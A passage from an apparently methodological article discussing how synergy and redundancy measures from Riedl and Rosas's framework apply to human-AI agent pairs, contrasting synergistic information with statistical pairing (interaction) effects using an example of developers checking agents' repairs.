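The rule gives the largest redundancy that the sources allow, so it also gives the largest synergy, which favours claims of emergence. With no redundancy, the example would still have 0.19 bits of synergy, so the choice of definition changes the amount of synergy here but not whether there is any. In other data, this lower limit can fall below zero, and then the choice of definition may decide whether there is any synergy. Riedl and Rosas concede that no definition suits every problem, and advise researchers to state which one they use and try a second.

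Estimates of synergy also need a lot of data and tend to come out too high. If every pairing appears only once in a log, the pairing predicts the outcome perfectly, even if the outcome was pure chance. Using a few broad categories helps, and shuffling the data shows how much synergy appears by chance. The full calculation is manageable for a human-agent pair, which has only two sources, but becomes unmanageable with six or more.

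### Emergence or an interaction effect?

Statisticians already call a result that depends on a combination an interaction effect, so a sceptic could object that "emergent" only makes it sound grander. Riedl and Rosas reply that they don't want to replace existing measures. Their framework adds a distinction between information that two sources share and information that neither has alone.

The distinction is real, but it doesn't match the claim about pairs, because synergistic information can be present without a pairing effect. Suppose the first developer checks 90% of agent A's repairs and 50% of agent B's, and the second checks 50% and 10%. The pairing effect is now zero, because the developers' and agents' averages predict all four figures exactly. Yet the minimum rule gives 0.15 bits of synergistic information about whether someone checks a given repair, almost the same as the 0.16 bits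 in the earlier table, where pairings accounted for two-thirds of the variance.

A pattern belongs to the pair when the user's and the agent's separate records don't fully explain it, even when combined. A pairing effect shows this, whereas synergistic information shows only that an observer learns more from knowing both the user and the agent than from knowing just one of them.

Whether a pairing effect appears can depend on the scale. The figures of 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% show no pairing effect in either percentage points or log-odds, but other sets of figures show one on one scale and not the other. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data, and test the result by predicting how often a user will check an agent she hasn't worked with before. If her record with other agents and the agent's record with other users predict this well, there is no need to call her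 behaviour emergent.
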